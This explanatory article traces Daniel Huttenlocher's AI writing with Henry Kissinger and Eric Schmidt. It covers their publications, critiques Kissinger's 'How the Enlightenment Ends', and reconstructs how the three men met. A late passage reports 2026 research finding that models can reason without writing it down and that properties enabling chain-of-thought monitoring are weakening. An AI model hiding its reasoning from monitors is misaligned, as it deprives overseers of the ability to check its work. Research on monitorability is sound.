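# Daniel Huttenlocher and the origins of his AI collaboration with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt

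## Huttenlocher, his co-authors and what they published

Daniel Huttenlocher is an American computer scientist and the first dean of the Schwarzman College of Computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. From 2019 to 2023, he published a book and several essays on artificial intelligence (AI) with two much better-known co-authors, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Kissinger had written about AI on his own in 2018, and he and Schmidt later wrote a second book with someone else.

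### From computer vision to a dean's office

Huttenlocher grew up in Chicago. His parents both worked at the University of Chicago, his father as a neurologist who worked on brain development and his mother as a professor of cognitive psychology. He could program before he reached high school, which was rare in the 1970s. At the University of Michigan he took a joint major in computer science and cognitive psychology because he wanted to bring the two disciplines together, according to MIT's 2022 profile, *Dan Huttenlocher ponders our human future in an age of artificial intelligence*. MIT News' *Dan Huttenlocher named inaugural dean of MIT Schwarzman College of Computing* (2019) gives the second subject as experimental psychology and dates the degree to 1980.

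He then went to MIT, where he earned a master's degree in 1984 and finished his doctorate at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988. He worked on speech recognition and computer vision, which aims to get machines to interpret images. In 2022 he told MIT that people in the field had assumed during his student years that vision would remain a research problem throughout their lifetimes, but that results now become products almost overnight. He gave this as his reason for considering social effects at the start of a project rather than afterwards.

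In 1988 Huttenlocher joined the computer science faculty at Cornell University and also took a post at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). He taught at Cornell in term, spent his summers at PARC and consulted for it remotely one day a week. He and his collaborators developed ways of treating an image as a graph, in which each pixel is a point and links join neighbouring points. Dividing the picture into objects then means deciding which links to keep. Researchers were still using some of these techniques more than twenty years later.

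His other line of research was about people. In the early 2000s, before Facebook, he and his colleagues studied the social networking site LiveJournal to learn why people join online communities. They found that the number of friends a person already had in a community mattered, as did the ties among those friends. This was some of the first work of its kind. It bears on the later collaboration more directly than his vision research does, because he, Kissinger and Schmidt wrote in 2021 about Google, Twitter and Facebook using AI to decide what their users see.

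He spent most of the rest of his career building institutions. In 2000 he co-founded a financial technology company, Intelligent Markets, and stayed involved for six years. At Cornell he had chaired the task force that created a faculty of computing and information science, and he became its dean in 2009. In 2012 he became founding dean of Cornell Tech, the university's new graduate school in New York City. The school came out of a competition that Mayor Michael Bloomberg had launched to bring an applied sciences campus to the city. It rented space in a Google building while its own campus was being built, which is how Huttenlocher came to know Schmidt. He joined Amazon's board in 2016 and became chair of the MacArthur Foundation, a large Chicago philanthropy, in 2018.

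MIT named Huttenlocher dean in February 2019, and he started that August. The college was a $1 billion project to bring computing into every field of study, and the dean's job included the ethics of automated decisions from the start. He told MIT News when he was appointed that such questions cannot be left to technologists, humanists, social scientists or even academics. By then he was a plausible partner for a statesman, because he was a working computer scientist who had spent a decade persuading other disciplines to share a building.

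### The two better-known authors

Kissinger (1923–2023) was born in Germany, taught history and government at Harvard for two decades, and served Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser (1969–75) and secretary of state (1973–77). He first became widely known for *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), a book about another new technology. His biographer Niall Ferguson, in the foreword to Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's *Genesis*, considers his late turn to AI entirely natural for that reason, though many people were puzzled that a man of 95 felt the need to take a position on it.

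Schmidt studied computing at Princeton and Berkeley. He was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, then executive chairman of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, until 2017. For the last few of those years Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory whose programs the trio most liked to use as examples. He described Kissinger to Blum (2026), an editor at Fortune, as "my best friend and mentor".

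### Self-play, AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Two of DeepMind's game programs recur in this writing, and both Atlantic essays base arguments on them. The programs learn through self-play. A program starts with the rules of a game and an arbitrary way of choosing moves. It plays against a copy of itself, records which side won, and adjusts its internal numbers so that it judges positions a little more accurately and favours the better moves a little more often. The improved version then plays itself, and the process repeats over millions of games. The program can learn from the rules and the final results alone, without anyone telling it what a good move looks like.

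AlphaGo played Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to check them all, and for decades programs played it badly. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, three to nothing. In his Atlantic essay *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Kissinger repeated a conference speaker's explanation that the machine, given the basic rules, played innumerable games against itself and learned from its mistakes. This slightly simplifies how the AlphaGo that beat Lee was trained, since it learned from a large collection of games between human players before it played against itself.

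The description fits AlphaZero much better. DeepMind announced this program in December 2017 and published the full account a year later. AlphaZero was given the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned entirely by playing against itself. (DeepMind also trained versions for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.) Before each move it looked ahead through possible continuations, and it learned to anticipate what that search would find. Kissinger wrote in 2018 that a few hours of this training had matched 1,500 years of human effort. *The Metamorphosis*, the trio's article in The Atlantic, put the time at less than 24 hours. The three men were struck by AlphaZero's style of play. It made moves that grandmasters and older chess programs would have thought odd or simply wrong, and won with them.

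A historian would understandably find this striking, because experts were learning something new about a very old human pursuit by studying a machine's games. But chess and Go suit the method unusually well. Their rules are exact, a game takes little time or computation to play, and the result is always clear. A negotiation or an arms race has none of these features, so AlphaZero's success at games is not enough to support conclusions about world politics.

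### The record of publications

The first essay, *How the Enlightenment Ends* (Kissinger, 2018), appeared in the June 2018 issue of The Atlantic under Kissinger's name alone, as a copy of the magazine's page confirms. Huttenlocher was first credited in August 2019, with Kissinger and Schmidt, on *The Metamorphosis* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2019).

The three authors were busiest in November 2021, when Little, Brown published *The Age of AI* and they placed shorter pieces around the same time. *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI* had appeared in The Wall Street Journal by 3 November, the date of a notice from the charity Aging with Dignity, *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Newsweek ran their article on military brinkmanship, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2021), *Machines Don't Blink*. So their better-known Journal essay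 on ChatGPT, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2023), *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, was their second in that newspaper. Their second book, *Genesis*, followed in 2024.

| Date | Work | Outlet or publisher | Byline |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | *How the Enlightenment Ends* | The Atlantic | Henry A. Kissinger |
| August 2019 | *The Metamorphosis* | The Atlantic | Henry A. Kissinger, Eric Schmidt, and Daniel Huttenlocher |
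| November 2021 | *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI* | The Wall Street Journal | Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher |
| November 2021 | *The Age of AI* | Little, Brown | Henry A. Kissinger, Eric Schmidt, Daniel Huttenlocher, with Schuyler Schouten |
| 12 November 2021 | *Machines Don't Blink* | Newsweek | Henry A. Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher |
| 1 November 2022 | *The Age of AI*, paperback | Back Bay Books | The same three authors, with Schouten as contributor |
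| 24 February 2023 | *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* | The Wall Street Journal | Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher |
| 19 November 2024 | *Genesis* | Little, Brown | Henry A. Kissinger, Craig Mundie, Eric Schmidt, with Eleanor Runde |

The paperback has caused some confusion about when *The Age of AI* was first published. EDRM's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, for instance, gives 2022, but the hardback was already out in November 2021, when the political scientist Joseph Nye reviewed it. Nye (2021) opened with an elder statesman, a retired technology executive and a computer scientist meeting in a bar.

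The trio summarized their case in the 2021 Journal essay. They wrote that since the Enlightenment, people have treated human reason as the main way of explaining the world, and that AI is now ending that monopoly. Their examples were AlphaZero; halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found in 2020 by using a computer model to screen millions of compounds; and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. They asked for a national commission of thinkers from many fields, which Kissinger had already proposed in 2018.

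By February 2023 OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which gave the three authors a new example that readers could try for themselves. As they explained in The Wall Street Journal's *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, its developers train a model to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, rather than through self-play, and then use human feedback to make its conversation more natural. Their central claim was that Enlightenment science advanced by steps anyone could test and teach, so that knowledge and understanding grew together, while a system like ChatGPT gives the answer without the steps. They tested it by asking for six references on Kissinger's views on technology. One of the titles was real but had the wrong date, and the rest were convincing inventions. They warned that people might defer to fluent answers, and that a few companies and states would probably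 control the largest models, because each cost, by their figure, more than $1 billion to train. They wanted schools to teach students to question the machine, and they preferred strong cultural norms to legal enforcement as a way to limit society's reliance on it. The experiment with the references is the best part of the essay. The weakest is a passage that borrows from quantum theory the idea that observation creates reality, and suggests that fast machine observers might speed up the process. Measurement in physics is a physical interaction, and having an AI as the observer does not change it.

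### The second book

Kissinger and Schmidt wrote two books on AI together, the first with Huttenlocher and the second, *Genesis*, with Craig Mundie. Mundie joined Microsoft in 1992 and retired in 2014 as its chief research and strategy officer.

Kissinger died on 29 November 2023, aged 100, and the book came out almost a year later. Schmidt and Mundie wrote in their tribute that he had worked on it to the end and that they completed it at his request. Its eight chapters cover subjects from discovery and the brain to politics, security and strategy. Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, thought he could recognise the separate voices in it, and attributed the optimism to the two technologists and the warnings to Kissinger, but this is his impression rather than a record of who drafted what.

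Little, Brown's announcement, *GENESIS* (2024), called the book the sequel to *The Age of AI* and named Huttenlocher as a co-author of the earlier book, but the publisher gave no reason why Mundie took his place. Mundie gave an interview on the day of publication, and *Machines Are Surpassing Humans in Intelligence* (Salvi, 2024) reported his decades of collaboration with Kissinger but did not explain how he became the third author. Schmidt spoke at the Nixon Library in March 2025 about writing two AI books with Kissinger. The Nixon Foundation's summary of the event mentioned Mundie but not Huttenlocher.

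Mundie may have been a natural choice for a final book, though this is a guess. He had known Kissinger since long before the AI project began. He also co-chairs unofficial talks with China on AI, according to *Craig Mundie* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and Kissinger spent part of his last year trying to get Washington and Beijing to discuss limits on the technology.

Judging by the dates, a quarrel looks unlikely. According to the reviewer at EDRM, Schmidt and Mundie prodded Kissinger into writing *Genesis* when he was 99, between May 2022 and May 2023. The trio's ChatGPT essay appeared in those same twelve months. The three thanked Eleanor Runde for research, and she is also named on the title page of *Genesis*, so one assistant worked on both their last joint essay and the book that followed it.

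Huttenlocher appears twice in the opening pages of *Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024), both times as co-author of *The Age of AI* in lists of earlier books. Ferguson does not mention him in the foreword. Any thanks to him would be in the acknowledgments, which begin on page 219.

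## Kissinger's 2018 essay "How the Enlightenment Ends"

"How the Enlightenment Ends", which Kissinger published in The Atlantic in 2018, is about what happens to a civilisation that can no longer explain the world it lives in. He came to the subject through a conference talk and some informal discussions with experts, and he admitted in the essay that he lacked technical competence. He worried that people might one day face machines as the Incas had faced Spanish culture, which they found incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring.

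### From the printing press to AI

Kissinger's argument starts with printing in the 15th century. He thought it had changed modern history more than any other technology, because it let people look for knowledge in evidence instead of church doctrine. Libraries grew, and the Age of Reason gradually replaced the Age of Religion. He credited the Age of Reason with the ideas behind the present world order. He used "the Enlightenment" to mean the European movement of the 17th and 18th centuries that made reason, rather than faith, the main test of knowledge.

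Kissinger thought the internet had already begun to undo this. He argued that people look things up online but seldom ask how the information fits with anything else, and rarely turn to history or philosophy. Search engines learn each user's preferences and adjust the results, so that "truth becomes relative". Social media surround people with others' opinions and leave them little time alone with their own. He thought politics suffered most, because campaigns can now target small groups with separate grievances, and leaders under pressure from all of them have no time to think. Kissinger offered no evidence for any of this, and similar complaints date back to at least 1545, when the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner protested that there were too many books.

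Kissinger argued that AI goes further than automation because automation deals with means, while AI "deals with ends; it establishes its own objectives". He inferred that AI is unstable, since a system that partly shapes its own achievements keeps changing as it takes in new data. His example was the driverless car, whose software has to make judgments because no programmer can foresee every situation on the road. He asked which the car would choose if it had to hit either a grandparent or a child, and whether it could give a reason. He supposed that its truthful answer would be either "I don't know" or "You would not understand".

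Kissinger then drew the essay's central contrast. He argued that the Enlightenment began with philosophical insights that a new technology spread, whereas AI is a powerful technology "in search of a guiding philosophy". The chronology is shaky. Gutenberg was printing in the 1450s, some two centuries before the Enlightenment, and Kissinger himself wrote earlier in the essay that printing had made the search for empirical knowledge possible. On that account, the technology came before the philosophy in the Enlightenment too. This undermines the contrast, but the long delay between the two gives him a reasonable argument for starting early on a philosophy for AI.

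### Three fears

Kissinger thought an AI system was more likely to misread its instructions because it lacked context than to turn on its makers, as machines do in science fiction. His example was Tay, a chatbot designed to make friendly conversation in the style of a 19-year-old girl, which produced racist and sexist remarks instead. By his account, Tay could not identify what its designers meant by "friendly" and "reasonable". He asked whether anyone could have taught it the meaning of "offensive", a word on which people disagree, and whether small deviations in such systems might grow into catastrophes.

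Tay fits this explanation badly. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had deliberately fed it abuse and got it to repeat some of it. It failed less because of an ambiguous instruction than because its designers had not planned for hostile users. The example supports Kissinger's fear of unintended results, but not his explanation for them.

He also feared that AI might change how people think and what they value even when it does exactly what they ask. Go players, he wrote, had played to win but also to learn strategies that might help them elsewhere, whereas AI "knows only one purpose: to win". AlphaGo beat the champions with moves no one had conceived, which changed the nature of the game, and Kissinger asked whether people could learn those moves. Professionals soon took up openings that their teachers would have called mistakes. But Lee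 Sedol retired in 2019 and gave the programs as a reason, because even the best human player could no longer be the best, which is close to what Kissinger had in mind. Kissinger also asked whether children should learn their values by talking to "untethered algorithms".

Kissinger's deepest worry was that AI may reach the right results without being able to explain them. He wrote that every civilisation has had some way of explaining the world: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the 19th century and ideology in the 20th. If machines find better answers than people do, and no one can follow how, societies will live in a world they cannot interpret. In a blog post on the essay, Wladawsky-Berger (2019), a former IBM executive, gave a technical reason why such answers are hard to explain. A learning system works through small adjustments to the numerical weights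 that connect a huge number of artificial neurons, and these adjustments do not resemble the steps of a human argument.

Kissinger suspected that the name "artificial intelligence" was a mistake. He thought these machines memorise and compute, and that people who treat this as thinking, and then copy it or simply accept its results, may lose the ability to think for themselves. Willard McCarty, a scholar of digital humanities, agreed that the machines do not think in the sense people have known. But he added in *questions about AI from an unexpected source* (McCarty, 2021) that what they do came out of a very long programme of mimicry, in which researchers used Alan Turing's rough definition of machine intelligence as their method.

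### A commission and a change of habits

Kissinger said AI developers were as inexperienced in politics and philosophy as he was in technology, and that they should ask themselves the questions he had raised and build the answers into their engineering. He also wanted the president to consider appointing a group of distinguished thinkers to help work out what the country wanted from AI. He complained that philosophers had left the subject to scientists and companies, who had every incentive to push discoveries further but little incentive to understand them. Government, he said, cared mainly about AI's uses in security and intelligence.

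Both proposals lack detail. Kissinger did not say who should sit on the commission or what it should decide, and he did not tell engineers what to do differently. Congress did create a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, which Schmidt later chaired, but as its name suggests, it emphasized security, which was the emphasis Kissinger had complained about. His questions have at least reached some future developers. In September 2024, Michael Wollowski of the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, an engineering college in Indiana, put the questions he found most thought-provoking in The Atlantic essay on slides for a computer science course.

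### Who sets the objectives

The claim that AI "establishes its own objectives" is wrong about both of Kissinger's main examples, AlphaGo and AlphaZero. DeepMind's researchers set the objectives for both programs. With AlphaZero, they scored each finished game as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The program learned to raise that score, but it could not switch to another goal, such as playing beautifully or playing a different game.

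The choice of score affected how AlphaGo played. Its designers rewarded winning but gave nothing extra for winning by a lot, so the program would give up points if that made victory more certain. It won its first game against Ke Jie in 2017 by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Kissinger partly recognized that people choose the program's goal. In the same essay, he wrote that AI has the single purpose of winning, and that it will probably win "any game assigned to it", which implies that someone assigns the game.

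The programs did learn for themselves how to win. They arrived at plans that no one had written into them, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage, and these were so unfamiliar that they could easily look like new purposes. Learning programs therefore differ from older automation in their means, because they work out their own methods instead of following ones that people wrote.

His remark that AI systems are in "constant flux" needs a similar correction. It applies to a chatbot like Tay, which learned from its users during conversations, but the version of AlphaGo that played Lee had finished its training and did not change during the match. Developers usually release a model in this fixed state and later replace it with a new version.

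Much of Kissinger's argument holds without the idea that machines choose their own goals. His fears about human thought and unexplained results never depended on it, and his fear of unintended results becomes stronger without it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can seldom specify objectives completely and correctly in the real world, so a machine may do harm by pursuing exactly the goal it was given. He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Kissinger saw part of this difficulty when he doubted that programmers could make AI safe by requiring it to be "ethical" or "reasonable", since whole academic disciplines have grown out of disagreement over what such words mean.

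The correction also changes who is responsible. Since people choose the machines' goals, it is fair to ask which people and on what grounds. If machines chose their own goals, their makers could claim to have had no say. Kissinger's appeal to developers makes more sense on this view than on his own.

### What his critics said

Timothy Carone, who teaches information technology at Notre Dame's business school, objected to generalizing from games to everything else. Carone (2018), in *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI*, asked readers to imagine chess with one set of rules in Chicago on Tuesdays and another in Moscow on Thursdays. He argued that handling insurance claims or running a supply chain is more like this version of chess, because no one can write down all the rules and they keep changing. The point was fair in 2018, but it has weakened now that AI agents carry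 out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. Carone did concede that an AI system's actions can be hard to explain. He noted that after a self-driving car killed someone in Tempe, Arizona, investigators had the car's telemetry but could not determine from it why the car had hit the victim.

The best reply from a computer scientist came from Stuart Shieber of Harvard, in Axios' *Will AI make us dumb?* (2018). Shieber said that people do not give up their moral responsibility because autonomous systems exist, and that they should either design systems that behave at least as well as people do or keep a human involved. This answers Kissinger's fear of machines running free of ethical norms by holding people responsible for how the machines are designed and used. Kissinger could reply that keeping a human involved only works if that person can tell a good decision from a bad one, which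 is difficult when the system cannot give its reasons. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington told Axios that human abilities might atrophy, although he thought it more likely that people would go on making complex decisions with advice from machines. If Weld's worry is justified, the human in Shieber's scheme may end up approving whatever the machine proposes.

The philosopher Yuk Hui rejected the idea in Kissinger's title. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, Hui (2019) asked why more capable machines should mean the end of the Enlightenment. Kissinger treated philosophy and technology as separate, with technology spreading philosophy, whereas Hui thinks that a technology already contains a way of reasoning. European ships and weapons carried the Enlightenment around the world, and countries that adopted modern technology were also drawn into the European idea of progress.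 On this view, AI continues the Enlightenment, and the trouble is that hardly anyone questions the guiding philosophy it already has.

Hui also pointed out that Kissinger told computer scientists to learn from philosophy without saying which philosophy. He linked the essay's gloom to Kissinger's undergraduate thesis at Harvard, which dealt partly with Oswald Spengler, the German writer who thought civilisations grow and die like living things. He also questioned why the end of the Enlightenment should lead to a call for an American national project. A race for AI, he argued, assumes that there is only one direction. He borrowed a point from school physics, that velocity has a direction as well as a size, so a body can accelerate by turning. He wants many "cosmotechnics", his word for ways of making and using technology that grow out of different cultures' ideas of the universe and the human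 place in it. He would keep machine learning but give it purposes other than efficiency. He does not say what an AI system built this way would do differently, and he concedes that China or Russia would lose its competitive edge by slowing down.

Kissinger could accept most of Hui's history and still keep his main point. He valued the Enlightenment because people worked things out for themselves, and a society gives that up when it takes correct answers from a machine without being able to follow them, however much calculation goes on. Darrin McMahon, a historian of the Enlightenment, told Axios that the period had promoted a profit-and-loss kind of reasoning at which computers excel, which supports Hui, but he also said that "something else has to tell us what to live for", which supports Kissinger.

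Kissinger admitted that he didn't know which philosophy to adopt. At MIT in February 2019, the columnist Thomas Friedman asked him whether AI would bring a new Enlightenment or a new Dark Age, and he replied, "We don't know," according to Wladawsky-Berger. Among other things, he hoped to see, in ten years' time, ideas that would do for AI-based cyberattacks what arms control had tried to do for weapons fifty years earlier. That partly answers Hui's complaint about a national race, since arms control requires at least two countries to take part.

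Events in 2026 made the worry about unexplained results more concrete. In September some ten thousand OpenAI agents proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, and a computer checked the proof. Soon afterwards, Gamburd (2026) wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that no one was publicly known to have read all 166 pages of the proof. Kissinger had not foreseen that people might be certain of a result without knowing why it is true. Most of what AI does has no such check, so overseers rely partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI's researchers found that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several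 of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. The technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) added that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

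## How the three men came to work together

Kissinger signed the 2018 essay alone, but Schmidt had steered him towards the subject, and Huttenlocher was probably talking to them both before it came out. Nobody published a record of their early meetings. The evidence is mostly the three men's recollections in interviews, many of which they gave in late 2021 to promote *The Age of AI*, and their accounts differ.

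### What each man remembered

Kissinger's version starts with his distrust of Google. In an interview for TIME's *Henry Kissinger’s Last Crusade*, published in November 2021, he said he did not want one company to have a monopoly on supplying information, especially a company that tailored that information to what the public wanted or found plausible. Schmidt invited him to meet Google's algorithm team to show him that some thought and analysis went into choosing what users saw, but Kissinger was not reassured.

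Kissinger told TIME that he was in his nineties when he began to work with Schmidt. Schmidt set up and joined seminars of four or five people, which met every three or four weeks. For a while they only argued. "At the end of the period", they invited Huttenlocher, for his technical competence, to see how they could write the ideas down. A conference talk about a program that played Go took place between the visit to Google and the seminars, and Kissinger described it in the 2018 essay and in several later interviews.

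The seminars resemble meetings Kissinger had seen as a graduate student. He said in the same interview that professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech met most Saturday afternoons to ask what could be done about nuclear weapons, and that they came up with the idea of arms control. He wanted small groups to do the same for AI. He clearly thought that a few people asking questions was a good way to start, though he did not say that he and Schmidt had copied the Saturday meetings.

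Schmidt tells the story as one of friendship. In a November 2021 Newsweek interview, he recalled meeting Kissinger about a decade earlier. He said the first thing Kissinger told him was that his only problem with Google was that it was going to destroy the world, which Schmidt took as a challenge.

Schmidt has described his first meeting with Kissinger differently elsewhere. The Computer History Museum's *What Is Real?* (2021), a write-up of a public conversation with Schmidt and Huttenlocher, dates the meeting to Kissinger's visit to Google in 2008. Bonette (2024), in *Eric Schmidt ’76, Former Google CEO, Talks About the Future of AI*, reported a version Schmidt gave at Princeton, in which they met at a conference about 15 years earlier and Kissinger asked how to remove unfavourable results about himself from Google. Schmidt then invited him to the company, where Kissinger told the assembled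 staff that Google was a threat to modern civilisation. The order of events varies, but most accounts include the visit and the accusation, and a first meeting around 2008 or 2009 fits best. That date also fits Schmidt's remark at Harvard in December 2025, reported in Alma Mater's *Kissinger and the Future of AI*, that Kissinger was in his eighties when they first met, since Kissinger turned 90 in May 2013.

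Huttenlocher got to know Schmidt in the Google building on Eighth Avenue in New York while Cornell Tech was a tenant there. According to MIT's 2022 profile, the two enjoyed talking, and sometimes arguing, about the promises and perils of AI. Schmidt was discussing the same subject with Kissinger, and the three got together "by happenstance," in the words of Adam Zewe, who wrote the profile.

The profile also calls Schmidt Google's chief executive at the time, but he was executive chairman by 2012, when Cornell Tech moved into Google's offices. Metis Strategy, a consultancy that interviewed Huttenlocher while the school was there, noted that the permanent campus would not be ready until 2017, so Huttenlocher and Schmidt probably met between 2012 and 2017.

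Kissinger's and Huttenlocher's accounts can both be true, although Kissinger did not mention the building and Huttenlocher did not mention the seminars. Schmidt knew each of them separately, so he probably brought them together. That could easily have felt like chance to Huttenlocher and like an invitation to Kissinger.

### The date of the Go talk

Kissinger wrote in The Atlantic in June 2018 that AI had been on the agenda of "a conference on transatlantic issues" three years before, which points to 2015. TIME, however, placed the talk at the 2016 meeting of Bilderberg, a yearly private conference of European and North American leaders. Fortune (2023) gave the same year but took it from TIME, so it adds no independent support. Kissinger's remark to Newsweek in November 2021 that the talk was "five years ago" does support 2016.

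Judging by the agendas, the year was probably 2015. Bilderberg met that June at Telfs-Buchen in the Austrian Alps, and DW reported that the organisers had listed artificial intelligence as a topic. The Local listed Kissinger and Schmidt among the attendees. Schmidt sat on Bilderberg's steering committee, according to a Guardian report quoted in Truthdig's *What We Know (and Don’t Know) About This Year’s Bilderberg Meeting*. Two Google vice-presidents, one of them from DeepMind, were coming with him, and the Guardian presumed they would lead the session on AI.

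Fortune (2016) reported that Kissinger also attended the 2016 meeting in Dresden, so his attendance does not settle which meeting he described. But Bilderberg Meetings (2016) did not list AI among the topics it announced for that year. The closest was "technological innovation", which could have included a talk on AI but does not match Kissinger's description.

AlphaGo's record is stronger evidence. Kissinger remembered the speaker describing a program that "would soon challenge international champions". That was AlphaGo's position in June 2015. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, though DeepMind kept the result quiet until January 2016. By the time of the Dresden meeting, it had also beaten Lee Sedol in a match reported around the world. It had not yet played Ke Jie, so Kissinger's words could just about describe a talk in 2016, but a speaker that summer is very unlikely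 to have presented AlphaGo as a future challenger without mentioning its victory over Lee.

Two reports on Kissinger's February 2019 talk at MIT give different years. *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, gives 2016, while Wladawsky-Berger's post gives 2015. Neither report settles much. Wladawsky-Berger quotes the Atlantic essay at length and may have taken the year from it, while the student reporter may have misheard, or Kissinger may have misspoken.

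Kissinger was often imprecise about details when he talked about AI. In the same month, he told Newsweek that he had been introduced to it five years earlier and told TIME that he had studied it for four. He also called AlphaZero "the Deep Think computer". His 2018 essay is better evidence because he wrote it closest to the event and it agrees with both the agenda and AlphaGo's matches. If the conference was Bilderberg, as TIME reported, the talk almost certainly took place in June 2015.

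### Schmidt in the doorway

Kissinger wrote in the essay that he was about to skip the session when the opening of the presentation made him stay. That account does not mention Schmidt, but by late 2021 Kissinger was giving him a central role. He told Newsweek that Schmidt had stopped him and persuaded him to stay. He gave more detail in a conversation with Schmidt at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, apparently in December of that year. He said he had been trying to avoid the session when Schmidt, standing in the doorway, urged him to go back in because it would raise fundamental issues.

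Kissinger had already given Schmidt a part in the story at MIT in February 2019, according to The Tech, before the two had published anything together, so it seems unlikely that they added that part for their book tour. The versions are also broadly compatible, in that Schmidt got Kissinger to go back into the room and he stayed because of the talk.

Bilderberg's rules may explain why the essay leaves Schmidt out. Participants can use what they hear at a meeting, but they can't reveal who said it or who else was there. Consistent with the rule, Kissinger named neither the conference nor the speaker in 2018, but he was less careful by February 2019.

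Kissinger told the Council that he "slid into" AI by accident. It was an accident for him, since he had not planned to hear the lecture. Schmidt had more reason to want him there, because Schmidt helped run the conference and, if the Guardian was right about the speakers, they were his colleagues.

Kissinger added that he did not know Schmidt very well at the time. Schmidt has described a meeting in 2008, but a visit to Google and an argument about search results need not have made them close friends. Their friendship seems to have deepened through their work on AI. The earlier argument also influenced the 2018 essay, in which Kissinger complained that search engines make truth relative. He used nearly the same words in 2021 to explain what had worried him about Google before he knew anything about AI.

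### When Huttenlocher joined

In "The Metamorphosis", their August 2019 essay in The Atlantic, the three men wrote that they had "been meeting for three years", which puts the start in about the middle of 2016. This suggests that Huttenlocher was not a late recruit whom the other two brought in to help with the writing, as TIME's interview makes him sound. According to the Computer History Museum, they decided to write a book after four years of learning together, and the preface to *The Age of AI* also gives four years. Counting back four years from the book's publication gives late 2017, but counting back from when they settled down to write it, during the pandemic, gives 2016 again.

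Kissinger's chronology in TIME cannot be quite right. He went straight from the invitation to Huttenlocher to a year of Sunday meetings among the three men, which Huttenlocher told Newsweek took place during the pandemic. He omitted "The Metamorphosis", which Huttenlocher had signed before the pandemic began, so Huttenlocher cannot have joined just before those meetings. Perhaps Kissinger meant that he and Schmidt had invited Huttenlocher to help write that 2019 essay. But if they invited him after "How the Enlightenment Ends", the three had been meeting for little more than a year when they claimed to have been meeting for three years.

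Kissinger said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he had created groups that met informally, with Schmidt's help, and that he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had then formed a smaller group that met regularly. His account leaves open whether Huttenlocher had first been in one of the informal groups or met Kissinger only when the smaller group began.

The 2019 statement deserves more weight than the 2021 interview because all three men signed it and were describing the recent past. It may still slightly overstate how long they had all been talking together. Schmidt at first talked to Kissinger and Huttenlocher separately, so not all of them may have taken part in the three years of conversations from the start, and co-authors have some reason to make their partnership sound well established. Most likely, Huttenlocher joined the discussions in 2016 or 2017 and took on the writing later, and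 Kissinger, at 98, was remembering the writing, not the earlier discussions. This would also fit the Computer History Museum's statement that Huttenlocher met Kissinger while Huttenlocher was dean of Cornell Tech, a post he left in 2019.

It is less clear whether Huttenlocher helped to shape "How the Enlightenment Ends". Kissinger wrote in it that he had organised informal dialogues with the help of acquaintances in technology and the humanities, but he named none of them. These dialogues were probably the seminars that, by his later account, Schmidt set up. Huttenlocher, a computer scientist who ran a new graduate school in New York, would have been an obvious guest. If the three men had been meeting since 2016, he had up to two years to influence Kissinger before the essay appeared.

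Huttenlocher probably took part in some of the dialogues, but this is an inference from the dates. No list of participants has come to light, and MIT's profile does not credit him with any part in Kissinger's 2018 essay. The profile says that the three men's talks led to an article in The Atlantic, which must be "The Metamorphosis", and then to the book. The errors in Kissinger's essay are not evidence that Huttenlocher was absent. Schmidt, who has a doctorate in computing, was in the seminars, and the essay still claimed that AI sets its own objectives.

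### Kissinger at MIT in February 2019

On 28 February 2019 Kissinger spoke at the celebration that launched MIT's new college of computing. MIT's *Agenda* (2019) lists his discussion with Thomas Friedman under the title of Kissinger's Atlantic essay. Schmidt spoke earlier that day in a session on entrepreneurship. Huttenlocher, whom MIT had named dean of the college a week before the event, was not on the programme.

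The three men had met while Huttenlocher was still in New York. There is no sign that MIT brought them together, or that Huttenlocher, as the new dean, invited his friend Kissinger to speak at the college's launch. Lantow's *Met by protesters, Kissinger speaks at MIT on AI* quotes a statement by MIT's provost, who said that Kissinger's essay on the ethics and dangers of AI was directly relevant to the launch. The provost had to defend the invitation because about a hundred people were protesting outside. Some objected to Kissinger's record in government, including the bombing of Cambodia, and others to the college's financial ties. Its main donor, the investor Stephen Schwarzman, had given $350 million.

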